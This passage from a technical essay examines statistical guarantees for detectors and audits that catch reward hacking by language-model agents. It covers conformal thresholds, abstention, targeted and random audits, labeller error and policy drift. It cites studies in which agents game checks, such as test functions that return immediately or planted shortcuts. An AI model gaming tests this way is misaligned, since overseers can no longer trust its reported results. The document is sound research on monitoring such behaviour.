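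The developer doesn't need to divide δ among the thresholds. The procedure can choose a bad threshold, meaning one whose true error rate is above the target, only if the first bad threshold in the sequence passes its test. That happens with probability at most δ, so the procedure chooses a bad threshold with probability at most δ. Kotte (2026) points out in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that this argument doesn't require the error rate to change steadily. The developer does have to fix the order without looking at the labels. The first threshold should also let the detector decide enough runs to have a chance of passing, because if it fails, the search ends with nothing certified.

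### One test for each class

A detector can bound false alarms and misses separately by combining the two conformal tests from the earlier sections. The test against honest runs gives a p-value p and rules out "honest" if p ≤ α₀. The test against hacks gives p₁ and rules out "hack" if p₁ ≤ α₁. The detector gives a verdict only if exactly one class is left.

| | "Hack" remains (p₁ > α₁) | "Hack" ruled out (p₁ ≤ α₁) |
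| --- | --- | --- |
| "Honest" remains (p > α₀) | ambiguous: send to a person | clear |
| "Honest" ruled out (p ≤ α₀) | flag | unfamiliar: send to a person |

The earlier bounds still hold, so the detector flags an honest run with probability at most α₀ and clears a hack with probability at most α₁. In the earlier example with 199 honest runs and 41 hacks, the detector would clear runs that score below 55, flag those above 74, and send the rest to a person.

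*Learning Confidence Sets using Support Vector Machines* (2018) credits this framework, which sets a separate error limit for each class, to a 2014 paper by Lei. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) states the optimisation problem as making the ambiguous region as small as possible while keeping both error rates within their limits.

Calibrating both classes together can produce far more errors in one class than the target allows. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026) checked synthetic passport photos against 14 requirements, most of them rarely violated. With one threshold for both classes and a 10% error target, the method wrongly ruled out "violation" for 63% of photos with posterisation (visible bands of colour). Separate thresholds reduced this to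 11%.

Separate thresholds did not make the checks more accurate overall. They led to a retake for 10.4% of decisions and false alarms on 3.9% of compliant cases. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova tuned another pair of thresholds by trial on the calibration data. This pair led to fewer retakes (7.3%) and fewer false alarms (1.5%), but slightly more violations were accepted and there was no guarantee.

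### A thousand runs

Return to honest scores from N(0,1) and hack scores from N(2,1), with α₀ = 5% and α₁ = 10%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the calibration sets are so large that the thresholds are exact. Five percent of honest runs score above 1.645, so the detector flags runs above that score. Ten percent of hacks score below 2 − 1.282 = 0.718, so it clears runs below that score. With 980 honest runs and 20 hacks, the expected numbers are:

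| | Cleared | Sent to a person | Flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest runs | 748 | 183 | 49 | 980 |
| Hacks | 2 | 5 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 750 | 188 | 62 | 1,000 |

The automation rate is 81%. Both error rates are within their limits, but 51 of the 812 automatic verdicts (6.3%) are wrong. A test rules out the true class on 5.1% of all runs, and the error rate among verdicts is higher because abstaining reduces the number of verdicts without removing these errors. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give the general error rate among verdicts as (ε − E)/S, where ε is the probability that the tests rule out the true class, E is the probability that they leave no class, and S is the probability that they leave exactly one.

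No run in this example is unfamiliar, because the flagging threshold is above the clearing threshold. If hacks scored 4 on average instead of 2, the clearing threshold would be 2.72, and runs that scored between 1.645 and 2.72 would look unusual for both classes. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) likewise shows that a region with no label appears when the permitted error rates are high, and that an ambiguous overlap replaces it as they are lowered. The developer could therefore lower α₀ or α₁ until the unfamiliar region disappears.

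A detector that uses a single suspicion score won't label every unfamiliar run "unfamiliar". If a new kind of hack scores 0, it looks like a typical honest run, so the detector clears it. Recognising unfamiliar runs more generally requires a separate measure of how typical a run is of each class. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) estimates how densely each class's examples surround a new input, and its classifier gives no label in most of the input space. This approach would send more new kinds of hack to people, provided the hacks look different from honest runs in the features the detector uses.

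### Do the flags need review too?

Only 13 of the 62 automatic flags, about a fifth, are hacks, and a run at the flagging threshold has a 6.9% chance of being one. Flagging that run automatically is better than reviewing it only if a false alarm is less than 1/0.931, or about 1.07, times as bad as an extra review. A trainer who subtracts a little reward from flagged runs might accept this threshold, but an evaluator about to report that a model cheated probably should not.

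If people also review the flagged runs, they read 250 runs in total, a quarter of all runs, and see 18 of the 20 hacks. The flagged runs have the highest rate of hacks, about one in five, compared with one in 36 among the ambiguous runs, so it would be odd to have people review the ambiguous runs but not the flagged ones.

The answer changes when hacks are common. If 30.5% of runs were hacks, the share Huang and colleagues found on open-ended research tasks, the same thresholds would produce about 230 flags, 85% of them correct. The number of ambiguous runs would rise only slightly, from 188 to 209.

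### The least a detector can abstain

Suppose a detector without abstention is wrong on a share μ of runs, and we want it to be wrong on at most a share α of the runs it decides. Let q be the share on which it abstains. The decided runs contribute at most α(1 − q) errors, and the others at most q, which happens if the detector would have been wrong on every one of them. So μ ≤ α(1 − q) + q, and therefore

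q ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

A detector that is wrong on 6.9% of runs, roughly the error rate of the best detectors on RH-Detect, must abstain on at least 5% of runs to lower its error rate to 2% on the rest. Out of 1,000 runs, it gets 69 wrong. If it abstains on 50 of those 69 and no others, it makes 19 errors in 950 verdicts, which is 2%.

No detector abstains only on the runs it would have gotten wrong. If it would have been wrong on a share e of the runs it sends to people, the same calculation gives q = (μ − α)/(e − α). With e = 25%, reaching a target error rate of α = 2% means abstaining on 21% of runs. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 test, the lowest possible abstention rate for a 2% target was 4.6%, and the network abstained on 15% of images.

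Kotte proves a slightly more general version of the floor and uses it as a check before any calibration. In tests on tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions, average losses were often far above the target. At strict targets, the fixed-order search certified only 51 to 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, depending on how Kotte computed the upper limit.

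The floor holds if the detector keeps its original verdicts on the runs it decides. Otherwise, when hacks are rare, the detector could meet the target without abstaining by clearing every run, which would be useless.

### Language-model judges that abstain

The best-developed systems of this kind judge which of two answers people would prefer. None of the results below concern reward hacking, but the same set-up applies directly to a detector that chooses between "hack" and "honest" instead of between two answers.

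In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) introduced certified abstention for such judges. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is too low, the case goes to a stronger model, and if the last model's confidence is also too low, the system abstains. To measure confidence, they show each model sample preferences from several human annotators, ask it to judge once in the role of each annotator, and average the probabilities. They set the confidence thresholds by fixed-sequence testing, which gives a high-probability guarantee.

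The experiments used 500 labelled pairs for calibration, set δ to 10%, and repeated the main tests on 1,000 random splits of the data. On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the system judged 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of splits. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the sample error rate alone automated a similar share of pairs (57.7%) but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. On chatbot conversations, the system judged 63.2% of pairs at a target of 85% agreement and 79.1% at a target of 80%.

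A reward-hacking detector could use the same cascade, starting with a cheap model that reads the transcript, then a stronger model that also sees the grader's records, and finally a person. Jung and colleagues also found that the pairs their system declined to judge were harder for people, who agreed with one another less on those pairs (81.5%) than on the ones it judged (90.2%).

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) aims for an average guarantee instead, which should permit more automatic judgments. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and SCOPE averages the two probabilities. The closer the average is to 50%, the higher the uncertainty. In calibration, each accepted judgment counts −α if it is correct and 1 − α if it is wrong. SCOPE uses the most lenient threshold at which these values sum to −1 or less. At α = 10%, this allows no errors in ten accepted judgments, one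 in 20 or nine in 100.

Badshah and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 pairs, tested on another 1,000, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error rate on the three main benchmarks was between 9.7% and 9.9%. The automation rate ranged from 25% to 98%, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The table gives the results for MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, with the abstention floor calculated from each judge's error rate.

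| Judge | Error rate without abstention | Floor for a 10% target | Abstention with SCOPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.2% | 18% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4% | 15% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.6% | 13% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 15% | 46% |

On JudgeBench, which has harder questions on reasoning, mathematics and code, Qwen2.5-7B could judge only 2% of pairs and Qwen2.5-14B only 11%. Judging whether an agent cheated on a long technical task may be more like JudgeBench than MT-Bench.

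The error rate among the judgments SCOPE accepts can exceed α even when the calibration and test pairs are exchangeable, contrary to SCOPE's theorem as stated. Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its uncertainty scores are pure noise. There is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that the ten least uncertain calibration judgments are all correct, and when they are, SCOPE accepts some new judgments at α = 10%. Because the scores are noise, 20% of those accepted judgments will be wrong. The proof fails because the new pair is no longer exchangeable with the calibration pairs once the threshold has been set using the calibration pairs alone.

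*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* analyses a closely related rule and adds a term for this effect. Let K be the largest number of ranks the threshold moves when we leave out one case, and E[K] its average. For α up to 50%, the expected share of all cases that get a wrong verdict can exceed α times the automation rate by at most 2(1 − α)E[K]/(n + 1). With 1,000 cases, α = 10% and an average K of 5, the excess is at most 0.9% of all cases. If the detector decides half of the cases, its error rate on those is at most 11.8%. K is usually small when the confidence score ranks cases well, which may be why SCOPE stayed within its target in the tests.

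Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE judged 25% to 54% of MT-Bench pairs, while the method from *Trust or Escalate* judged 17% to 23%. The comparison is biased toward SCOPE because they gave the older method a confidence score with only three possible values. The older method also offers a high-probability guarantee, which is worth sending some more runs to a person if a reward-hacking detector will use one calibration set for months. SCOPE exceeded its target error rate when the calibration pairs came from an easier benchmark than the test pairs.

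### When reviewers run out of time

If each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing the 188 ambiguous runs in the example takes 47 hours. If the team has time for only 100 reviews per 1,000 runs, it can't keep both the false-alarm rate at 5% and the miss rate at 10% with this detector. It would have to review more runs or accept a higher rate of false alarms or misses.

Reading a random 100 of the ambiguous runs and clearing the rest would raise the miss rate to about 22%. Raising the clearing threshold from 0.718 to about 1.05 is better, because it also leaves 100 ambiguous runs but gives a miss rate of 17%. The developer can calibrate that threshold in advance, so the 17% comes with a guarantee.

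The team could also stop flagging automatically and read the 100 runs with the highest scores. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they find about 15 of the 20 hacks and no honest run loses its reward, but the miss rate is 26%. This looks attractive for an evaluator. A trainer could also drop the unread runs from the training data, but in this example the ambiguous runs include 19% of all honest runs. Always dropping them would bias the training data towards honest work that looks unsuspicious.

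Using several detectors can sharply increase the number of runs sent to a person. When Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova required a 90% probability that all 14 checks on a photo were right, 96% to 100% of photos needed a retake. Guarding only against misses is easier. If a system has one detector for each kind of hack and clears a run only when all of them clear it, the miss rate for each kind stays within that detector's own limit, though the detectors' false alarms and abstentions still add up.

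### The detector alone or the whole process

A bound on the detector's errors doesn't cover what happens after a run reaches a person. The miss rate of the whole process is

P(detector clears | hack) + P(person reviews | hack) × P(reviewer clears | hack under review).

If reviewers wrongly clear 20% of the hacks they see, then in the example of 1,000 runs, the detector misses two hacks and reviewers miss one of the five ambiguous ones. The whole process therefore misses 15% of the hacks, even though the detector meets its guarantee of missing at most 10%. If people review the flags too, they see 18 hacks and miss about 3.6 of them, which raises the total to 28%. Reviewing the flags protects honest runs, but it also lets reviewers overrule correct flags.

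*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) calibrates the combined process directly. A primary model acts alone when it scores one option well above the others. Otherwise a guardian, which can be a stronger model or a human expert, chooses among the leading options. The method uses conformal risk control to bound the average loss of the final choices, as judged by the guardian. The bound therefore limits the loss from not asking the guardian every time, but it does not account for the guardian's mistakes.

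For a detector with two verdicts, this loss is 1 when the detector decides alone and the reviewer would have disagreed, and 0 otherwise. Its average is the number of wrong automatic verdicts divided by the number of all runs, including those sent to a person. This average cannot rise as the detector abstains more, so ordinary conformal risk control works without the complications that arise with the error rate among decided runs. With 499 labelled runs and a 2% target, the developer can choose the most lenient threshold that gives at most nine wrong automatic verdicts, since (9 + 1)/500 = 2%. If hacks are rare, the developer can calculate the loss on labelled hacks alone, which gives the earlier test against hacks with its limit α₁.

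## Which runs must people label, and what if their labels are wrong?

Every bound so far depends on labelled runs, which are expensive. Using the rewards that training already records would be much cheaper, but the proof by Moya and colleagues mentioned in the first section rules out substituting them for labels.

### Why the training record is not enough

A policy could be trained on coding problems in either of two hypothetical worlds. In the clean world, every program that the automatic check accepts is correct. In the other, some accepted programs are hacks. Both worlds have the same starting policy, check and random numbers, so the policy writes the same first program in each. That program earns the same reward in both worlds because the check doesn't depend on whether the program is really correct. The training update is then the same too, so the policies are still identical at the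 next step. By induction, the two training records never differ, even if they include every gradient and probability.

A detector that uses only this record can't distinguish the two worlds, so it is as likely to raise an alarm when there are no hacks as when there are. If it detects hacking 80% of the time, it also raises a false alarm 80% of the time when there are no hacks, and a longer record doesn't help.

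Even if we know that hacks exist, we can't tell from the record which programs they are. If we divide the accepted programs into correct ones and hacks in any way, then swap the two labels, the new division fits the record equally well. Any conclusion the detector reaches about a program is therefore wrong under one of the two divisions. For the same reason, no training method that uses the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. This includes the common penalty for moving away from the original model, which limits how much the hacking rate can change but doesn't determine whether it goes up or down.

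The proofs assume that the check is fixed, that it accepts every correct response, and that neither the training nor the detector has any other information about correctness. Allowing the check to reject some correct responses only adds possible worlds, so it doesn't make detection easier. The assumption about other information matters most, and real detectors usually violate it. For example, a language model that reads a program already has information about what a sorting function should do, and can recognize that a run_tests() that returns immediately tests nothing. The accurate detectors described earlier are therefore consistent with the theorem, but their accuracy has to come from information beyond the reward. Audits can measure how reliable that information is.

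Audits can also improve training directly. Moya and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a check that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the check accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. They then added a correction that pushes the policy away from audited hacks, leaving out any part of the push that would change how fast acceptance grows. With this correction, 97.2% of answers were correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. These audits made no mistakes, which is easy to arrange for digit sequences but much harder for long agent runs.

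### When people label only the flagged runs

A team with little time for audits will naturally spend it on runs that look suspicious. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues had a person review submissions flagged by a language-model judge, the hidden tests or a check for edited test files. They reviewed 27 problems in total, spot-checked some unflagged submissions and assumed the rest were honest. They therefore describe their hacking rates as lower bounds.

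Because a person examined every flag, this procedure gives sound false-alarm counts as long as the unflagged submissions are honest. It can't count a hack that all the methods missed. Among 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code, the review confirmed 12 hacks, and GPT-5 as a judge had missed two of them, or 17%. If there were three more hacks that every method missed, GPT-5's miss rate would be 5 of 15, or 33%. Gabor and colleagues think it unlikely that many bad solutions passed both the hidden tests and the judge. That seems reasonable for short contest programs, but they expect detection to be harder in larger code bases.

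Labelling only flagged runs also makes a conformal threshold too high. If a detector flags 5% of honest runs, the only honest runs people label are the 5% with the highest scores. A new threshold calibrated to flag 5% of those would flag only 0.25% of all honest runs. With the bell-curve scores from the previous section, the share of hacks caught would fall from 64% to 21%.

Weighting the labels can correct for uneven auditing if every run had a known, nonzero chance of being audited. Each label's weight is one divided by its run's chance of being audited. Suppose a team audits every run that scores above 70 and a random tenth of the others. Labels for the high-scoring runs then get a weight of 1, and the other labels get a weight of 10.

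| Score | Runs | Audited | Honest | Hacks | Weight of each label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 70 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1 |
| 70 or below | 900 | 90 | 88 | 2 | 10 |

The weighted totals are 80 + 880 = 960 honest runs and 20 + 20 = 40 hacks. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector can flag 48 honest runs. Without weights, the team would count 168 honest runs and allow flags on only eight, a real false-alarm rate of about 0.8%. The error in the miss rate is worse. If the detector clears every run scoring 70 or below, the unweighted miss rate is 2 of 22 hacks, or 9%, but the weighted estimate is 20 of 40, or 50%.

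If the team had audited only runs above 70, no weighting could have revealed the hacks below 70. Very small audit chances also make the estimate noisy, because a few labels then carry most of the weight. The 50% figure above is based on two hacks, and finding one more would have raised it to 60%. Moya and colleagues use the same weights to estimate their training correction from partial audits, and give the same conditions and warning about noise.

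### A random audit of cleared runs

The weighted figures are estimates without a guarantee, but a team can get a guarantee about cleared runs by auditing a simple random sample of them. Suppose people audit 299 such runs and find no hacks. If 1% or more of the cleared runs were hacks, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the cleared runs are hacks.

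This argument doesn't require new runs to resemble older ones. The auditor supplies the randomness by drawing the sample, so the bound holds even if the policy changed yesterday or the detector's threshold was calibrated on another model. The cleared runs can include ten attempts at the same task, which would be a problem for the bounds in earlier sections. The auditor must fix the sample size in advance and draw the sample after the detector has given its verdicts, giving every cleared run an equal chance of selection. The bound covers only the cleared runs the auditor sampled from, so next week's runs need another audit.

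If the audit finds one hack, the 95% limit rises to about 1.6%. To certify a 1% limit while allowing for one hack, the auditor would have to plan for 473 runs from the start. At 15 minutes per run, even a 299-run audit takes about 75 hours.

A 1% bound on hacks among cleared runs can still permit a high miss rate. The detector from the first section caught 16 of 20 hacks in 1,000 runs. At ten times that scale, it would catch 160 of 200 hacks and clear 9,350 runs. If an audit of 299 cleared runs found no hacks, the 1% bound would allow about 93 hacks among all the cleared runs, so the audit would show only that the detector misses less than about 37% of hacks. The detector's real miss rate is 20%, and such an audit would find no hacks about 28% of the time. To establish a miss rate below 10% with 160 hacks caught, the team would need to audit about 1,600 cleared runs and find no hacks.

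Auditors can also overlook hacks. If they recognise only 80% of the hacks they examine, a clean audit of 299 runs supports a limit of 1.25% instead of 1%. The team has to estimate the 80% separately, for example by mixing known hacks into the sample without telling the auditors.

### Targeted audits for training

Random audits are the right choice for measuring errors, but targeted ones can be better for stopping hacking during training. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in the run_tests() environment from the first section. They started from a version of Qwen3-4B that already hacked in about a quarter of its responses and trained it for 40 more steps. They audited responses by running the problem's real test suite, with a budget of one third of the responses that passed the hackable check.

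The training method samples 16 responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A hack gets the strongest reinforcement when few of the other responses pass, and none when they all pass. Li and colleagues therefore audited whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes. They also changed the reward of each hack they caught from 3.5, the reward for a pass, to −2.5. These rewards are 3 points above and 3 points below the 0.5 given for a failed attempt.

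| Audits | Share of hacks in the last ten steps |
| --- | --- |
| None | 53% |
| Single responses, chosen at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups, chosen at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | near zero |

The ranges cover three training runs. The targeted audits removed nearly all hacking within about ten steps. They used about half as many labels as the random audits because fewer responses passed as the hacking stopped.

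The result depends on the targeting, the audit budget and the penalty. Targeted audits failed when the budget was 10% instead of a third, leaving hacking at 40% to 45%. They also failed when a caught hack received only the reward for a failed attempt. Random audits can work if the penalty is larger. In a second environment, based on arithmetic puzzles, Li and colleagues audited responses at random and divided each correction by the chance of an audit. This reduced hacking to below 1%, but the trained models' success rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of models trained with targeted audits.

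The same experiment shows why targeted labels are unsuitable for measurement. In the first five steps, when the policies were still similar, 55% to 63% of the responses labeled through targeting were hacks, compared with 44% to 46% of those labeled in random groups. An estimate of the share of hacks among passing responses based on the targeted labels would have been 10 to 17 points too high. Weighting can't fix this, because groups with many passes had no chance of being audited. Li and colleagues could report the true hacking rates because their audit was an automatic test suite, which they ran on every passing response only for measurement. A team that relies on human labelers would have to reserve part of its audit budget for a random sample.

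Li and colleagues assume that the stronger check is reliable, and warn that one with blind spots would push the policy towards them.

### Hacks in the honest calibration set

So far, we have assumed that the labels are correct. Suppose that 200 calibration runs labelled honest include four hacks that the labellers missed. For a 5% target, the rule flags a new run if it scores above the tenth-highest calibration score. If the four hacks have the highest scores, the tenth-highest score overall is the sixth-highest among the 196 honest runs. A new honest run exceeds that score with probability 6/197, so the real false-alarm rate is about 3% instead of 5%.

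The higher threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses. With the bell-curve scores from the previous section, the share of hacks below the flagging threshold rises from 36% to 45%. The effect is worse at stricter targets. For a 1% target, the detector would flag only runs that outscore the second-highest of the four hidden hacks.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give a general bound. With n₀ honest runs and n₁ hidden hacks in the calibration set, the false-alarm rate is at most

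α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of the hidden hacks that score at or below the threshold. In the example, the bound is 3.1% if all four hacks score above the threshold (F = 0). If they all score below it (F = 1), the bound is 5.1%. A few hidden hacks can therefore reduce the false-alarm rate a lot but hardly raise it.

The opposite mistake, labelling honest runs as hacks, does raise the false-alarm rate. If labellers wrongly remove four high-scoring honest runs from a set of 200, the threshold drops to the thirteenth-highest of the original scores, and the false-alarm rate becomes 13/201, or 6.5%. A team that deletes the most suspicious calibration runs without checking them makes the same mistake.

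Bashari and colleagues propose checking the highest-scoring calibration runs and removing only the confirmed outliers. They tested this on six image datasets, where the task was to detect images from a different source. The table shows the results for a 1% target with 3% outliers hidden in the calibration set.

| Treatment of the calibration set | False-alarm rate | Outliers caught, relative to no cleaning |
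| --- | --- | --- |
| No cleaning | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| Remove the top 3% unchecked | 2.7% | 2.8 |
| Check the top 50, remove confirmed outliers | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| Use only 50 checked at random | 0% | 0 |
| Perfect labels | 1.0% | 1.5 |

Removing the top scores unchecked catches the most outliers, but only because it breaks the bound on false alarms. Fifty random labels are too few here, since a 1% target requires at least 99 calibration cases. Checking the top 50 scores does nearly as well as having perfect labels. This doesn't distort the threshold much, because the honest cases among the 50 stay in the calibration set with the unchecked ones. The proof requires the number of checks to be at most α(n + 1), which is ten for a 5% target and 200 runs, but the method also worked with more checks in the tests.

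For reward hacking, the method would remove hidden hacks with high detector scores but not those that score like honest runs. As the formula shows, the remaining hacks barely affect the threshold, but the detector will miss new hacks like them.

Other work on noisy labels studies conformal methods that output a set of possible classes. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that wrong calibration labels usually make these methods more cautious than necessary, except in some cases of adversarial noise. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that wrong labels can make them either too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on how the scores are distributed. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the threshold that clean labels would give if the error rate is known and mistakes are equally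 likely for every input within each true class. Reward-hacking labels probably violate the last condition, because people are more likely to overlook a subtle hack than an obvious one.

### How often labellers disagree

People who label the same runs agree much more often on some tasks than on others. Two people who checked 200 web-agent runs for *Hippo* (2026) agreed on 195. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether conversations between AI agents contained persuasion, deception or coercion, and they agreed on only 68% of yes-or-no answers.

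Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's κ ("kappa") adjusts for this. It equals (a − e)/(1 − e), where a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. κ was 0.95 for the web-agent runs and 0.27 for the conversations.

Most agreement figures for reward hacking compare language models rather than people. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents data-modelling tasks with planted shortcuts that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged 1,258 runs and agreed on 93.6% (κ = 0.87). They agreed less on a task in which the correct answers were coin flips, so no honest method could beat 50% on average. The judges had to decide how far above 50% a score could be by luck, and they chose different thresholds.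 Claude called 11.7% of these runs hacks and GPT-5.4 called 21.0%. They still agreed on 86.4%, but judges who flagged runs at random at those two rates would agree on about 72%, so κ was only 0.52.

Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. People labelled 31 of the runs, and their label matched the judges' in 18 of the 23 clear cases where the two judges agreed. Prasad and colleagues don't treat this as an estimate of the judges' accuracy, because they deliberately chose mostly hard cases for people to label.

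Reviewers disagree more when they must make finer distinctions. When Huang and colleagues had three language models review research submissions, agreement (κ) was 0.76 to 0.82 on whether to flag or clear a submission. It fell to 0.60 to 0.63 when the models also had to separate honest runs from uncertain ones and hacks from mere attempts. Even settled human labels can be unreliable. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 agent runs that human annotators had labelled successful in another dataset, and judged eight to be failures.

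Dropping disputed runs, as Deshpande and colleagues did for TRACE when annotators disagreed strongly, gives cleaner labels, but the resulting bound doesn't cover new runs that people would dispute. It is safer to calibrate twice, once with the disputed runs labelled honest and once with them labelled hacks. The developer then uses the higher of the two flagging thresholds for the bound on false alarms, and the lower of the two clearing thresholds for the bound on misses. Both bounds hold as long as the disputes are all settled the same way, whether as honest or as hacks, but the detector will send more runs to a person.

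## Why does the guarantee fail when the policy changes?

Even perfect labels describe only the policy that produced the labelled runs, and developers keep updating their models.

The rank argument behind the false-alarm bound requires the new run to be equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. This no longer holds when the policy changes after calibration. In the earlier example with 199 honest runs, the rule flags any run that scores above 74. Suppose an update makes the policy comment on the test files in every run, which adds 10 points to each honest run's score. A run that would have scored 65 now scores 75, and the rule flags it. If 30 of the 199 calibration runs scored above 64, the new policy's false-alarm rate is about 15%, three times the target.

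Labelling more runs from the old policy wouldn't help, because they would only locate the old policy's threshold more precisely.

### Three kinds of change

An update to the policy can change how often it hacks, what its honest runs look like, or what its hacks look like. The table shows the effect of each change alone, using the earlier example, in which honest scores follow N(0,1), hack scores follow N(2,1) and 2% of runs are hacks. The detector clears runs that score below 0.718, flags those above 1.645 and sends the rest to a person.

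| Change | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Wrong verdicts | Hacks among cleared runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 10% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Hacks rise from 2% to 20% of runs | 5% | 10% | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| Honest runs score 0.77 higher | 19% | 10% | 28% | 0.4% |
| Hacks score 1 lower | 5% | 39% | 7.0% | 1.0% |

If the policy change affects only how often hacks occur, the bounds on false alarms and misses still hold, because the developer calibrated each one within a single class, but bounds that mix the classes do not. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for a detector that checks whether an attacker has manipulated the arguments of an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient of a payment. A bound calibrated only on attacked arguments holds however common attacks are, while the share of all arguments that are both manipulated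 and allowed through rises and falls with the frequency of attacks.

A change in honest behaviour affects the false alarm rate, and a change in the hacks affects the miss rate. When hacks are rare, a higher miss rate barely changes the overall share of wrong verdicts. In the last row of the table, the miss rate nearly quadruples, but the share of wrong verdicts rises only from 6.3% to 7.0%.

In practice, the three changes probably happen together. Suppose a policy used to fail honestly at hard tasks and now hacks them instead. Hacks become more frequent, and the honest runs no longer include those failures. Some detectors often flag such failures, so their false-alarm rate falls. The rate could also rise, for example if the policy's outputs start to mention shortcuts that it doesn't take.

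### How far the error rates can move

The total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ. It is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes:

TV(P, Q) = max over sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. Let P be the distribution of the old policy's honest runs, let Q be that of the new policy's, and let A be the set of runs that the detector flags. For any fixed threshold, the false-alarm rates under P and Q differ by at most TV(P, Q). Averaging over calibration sets then gives

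false-alarm rate under the new policy ≤ α + TV(P, Q).

Bista and colleagues state this bound for email, and Rahman and colleagues state it for tool calls. The same argument bounds the miss rate, using the distance between old and new hacks.

With α = 5% and a distance of 0.02, the new false-alarm rate is at most 7%, or about 69 of 980 honest runs instead of 49. With a distance of 0.3, the limit is 35%, or 343 runs, which is too high to be useful.

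These are worst cases, and the real change is often smaller. If honest scores follow a bell curve and the whole curve moves up, a distance of 0.02 means a shift of 0.05 standard deviations and a false-alarm rate of 5.5%. A distance of 0.3 means a shift of 0.77 standard deviations and a rate of 19%, as in the table. An equal shift down gives the same distance but lowers the rate to 0.8%. In one of Rahman and colleagues' tests, which made the detector gradually noisier, a fixed threshold exceeded its 2% budget only once the distance reached about 0.41. The worst-case false-alarm rate at that distance is 43%.

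For long transcripts, the distance is also very hard to estimate, partly because small differences accumulate. Suppose that at each of 264 commands, the new policy has a 1% chance of doing something the old policy never did. About 93% of its runs then contain at least one such command, so the distance between the two distributions of runs is at least 0.93. The bound on the false-alarm rate rises to at least 98%, even if the detector's scores have hardly changed.

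The detector decides by score, so a developer can instead use the distance between the score distributions, which is never larger. But measuring it requires labelled honest runs from the new policy. For a rule with one threshold, the relevant distance is the largest difference, across all possible thresholds, between the shares of old and new honest runs that score above the threshold. With 200 new honest runs, the estimate of that difference could be off by nearly 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, even if the old distribution were known exactly. The developer would do better to use those 200 runs to measure the false-alarm rate directly or to set a new threshold.

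The guarantee needs proof that the distance is small, and comparing unlabelled transcripts can't provide it either. Nearly every long transcript is unique, so even two samples from the same policy would have no transcripts in common and would look completely different. A developer could train a classifier to tell old runs from new ones, but this can only show that the distance is large. If the classifier is right 65% of the time on an even mixture, the distance is at least 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3. If it does no better than guessing, the distance may be small, or the classifier may be poor.

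Rahman and colleagues credit the bound to Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, whose *Conformal Prediction beyond Exchangeability* (2023) also covers weighted calibration data. The developer fixes a weight for each calibration run in advance. For independent runs, the excess over α is at most twice the weighted average of the total variation distances between each calibration run's source and the new run's source. Suppose half the calibration runs come from a recent version of the policy at distance 0.02 and half from an older one at distance 0.3. With equal weights, the excess is at most about 32 percentage points. If the recent runs get nine times the weight, it is at most about 10 points. The developer must know the distances to turn this into a guarantee.

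### Why training changes the policy

Reinforcement learning is designed to change the policy, and it can increase hacking while the reward improves. If the automatic check accepts 60% of responses and 10% of those are hacks, 54% of all responses are correct. If acceptance then rises to 70% but 30% of the accepted responses are hacks, only 49% of all responses are correct.

Moya and colleagues derive the exact condition under which the hacked share q, the share of accepted responses that are hacks, grows. They model training as a continuous series of tiny updates, with a fixed check that accepts every correct response. They divide responses into correct ones (G), hacks (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability, which is the direction of parameter change that raises this logarithm fastest. The hacked share grows if and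 only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

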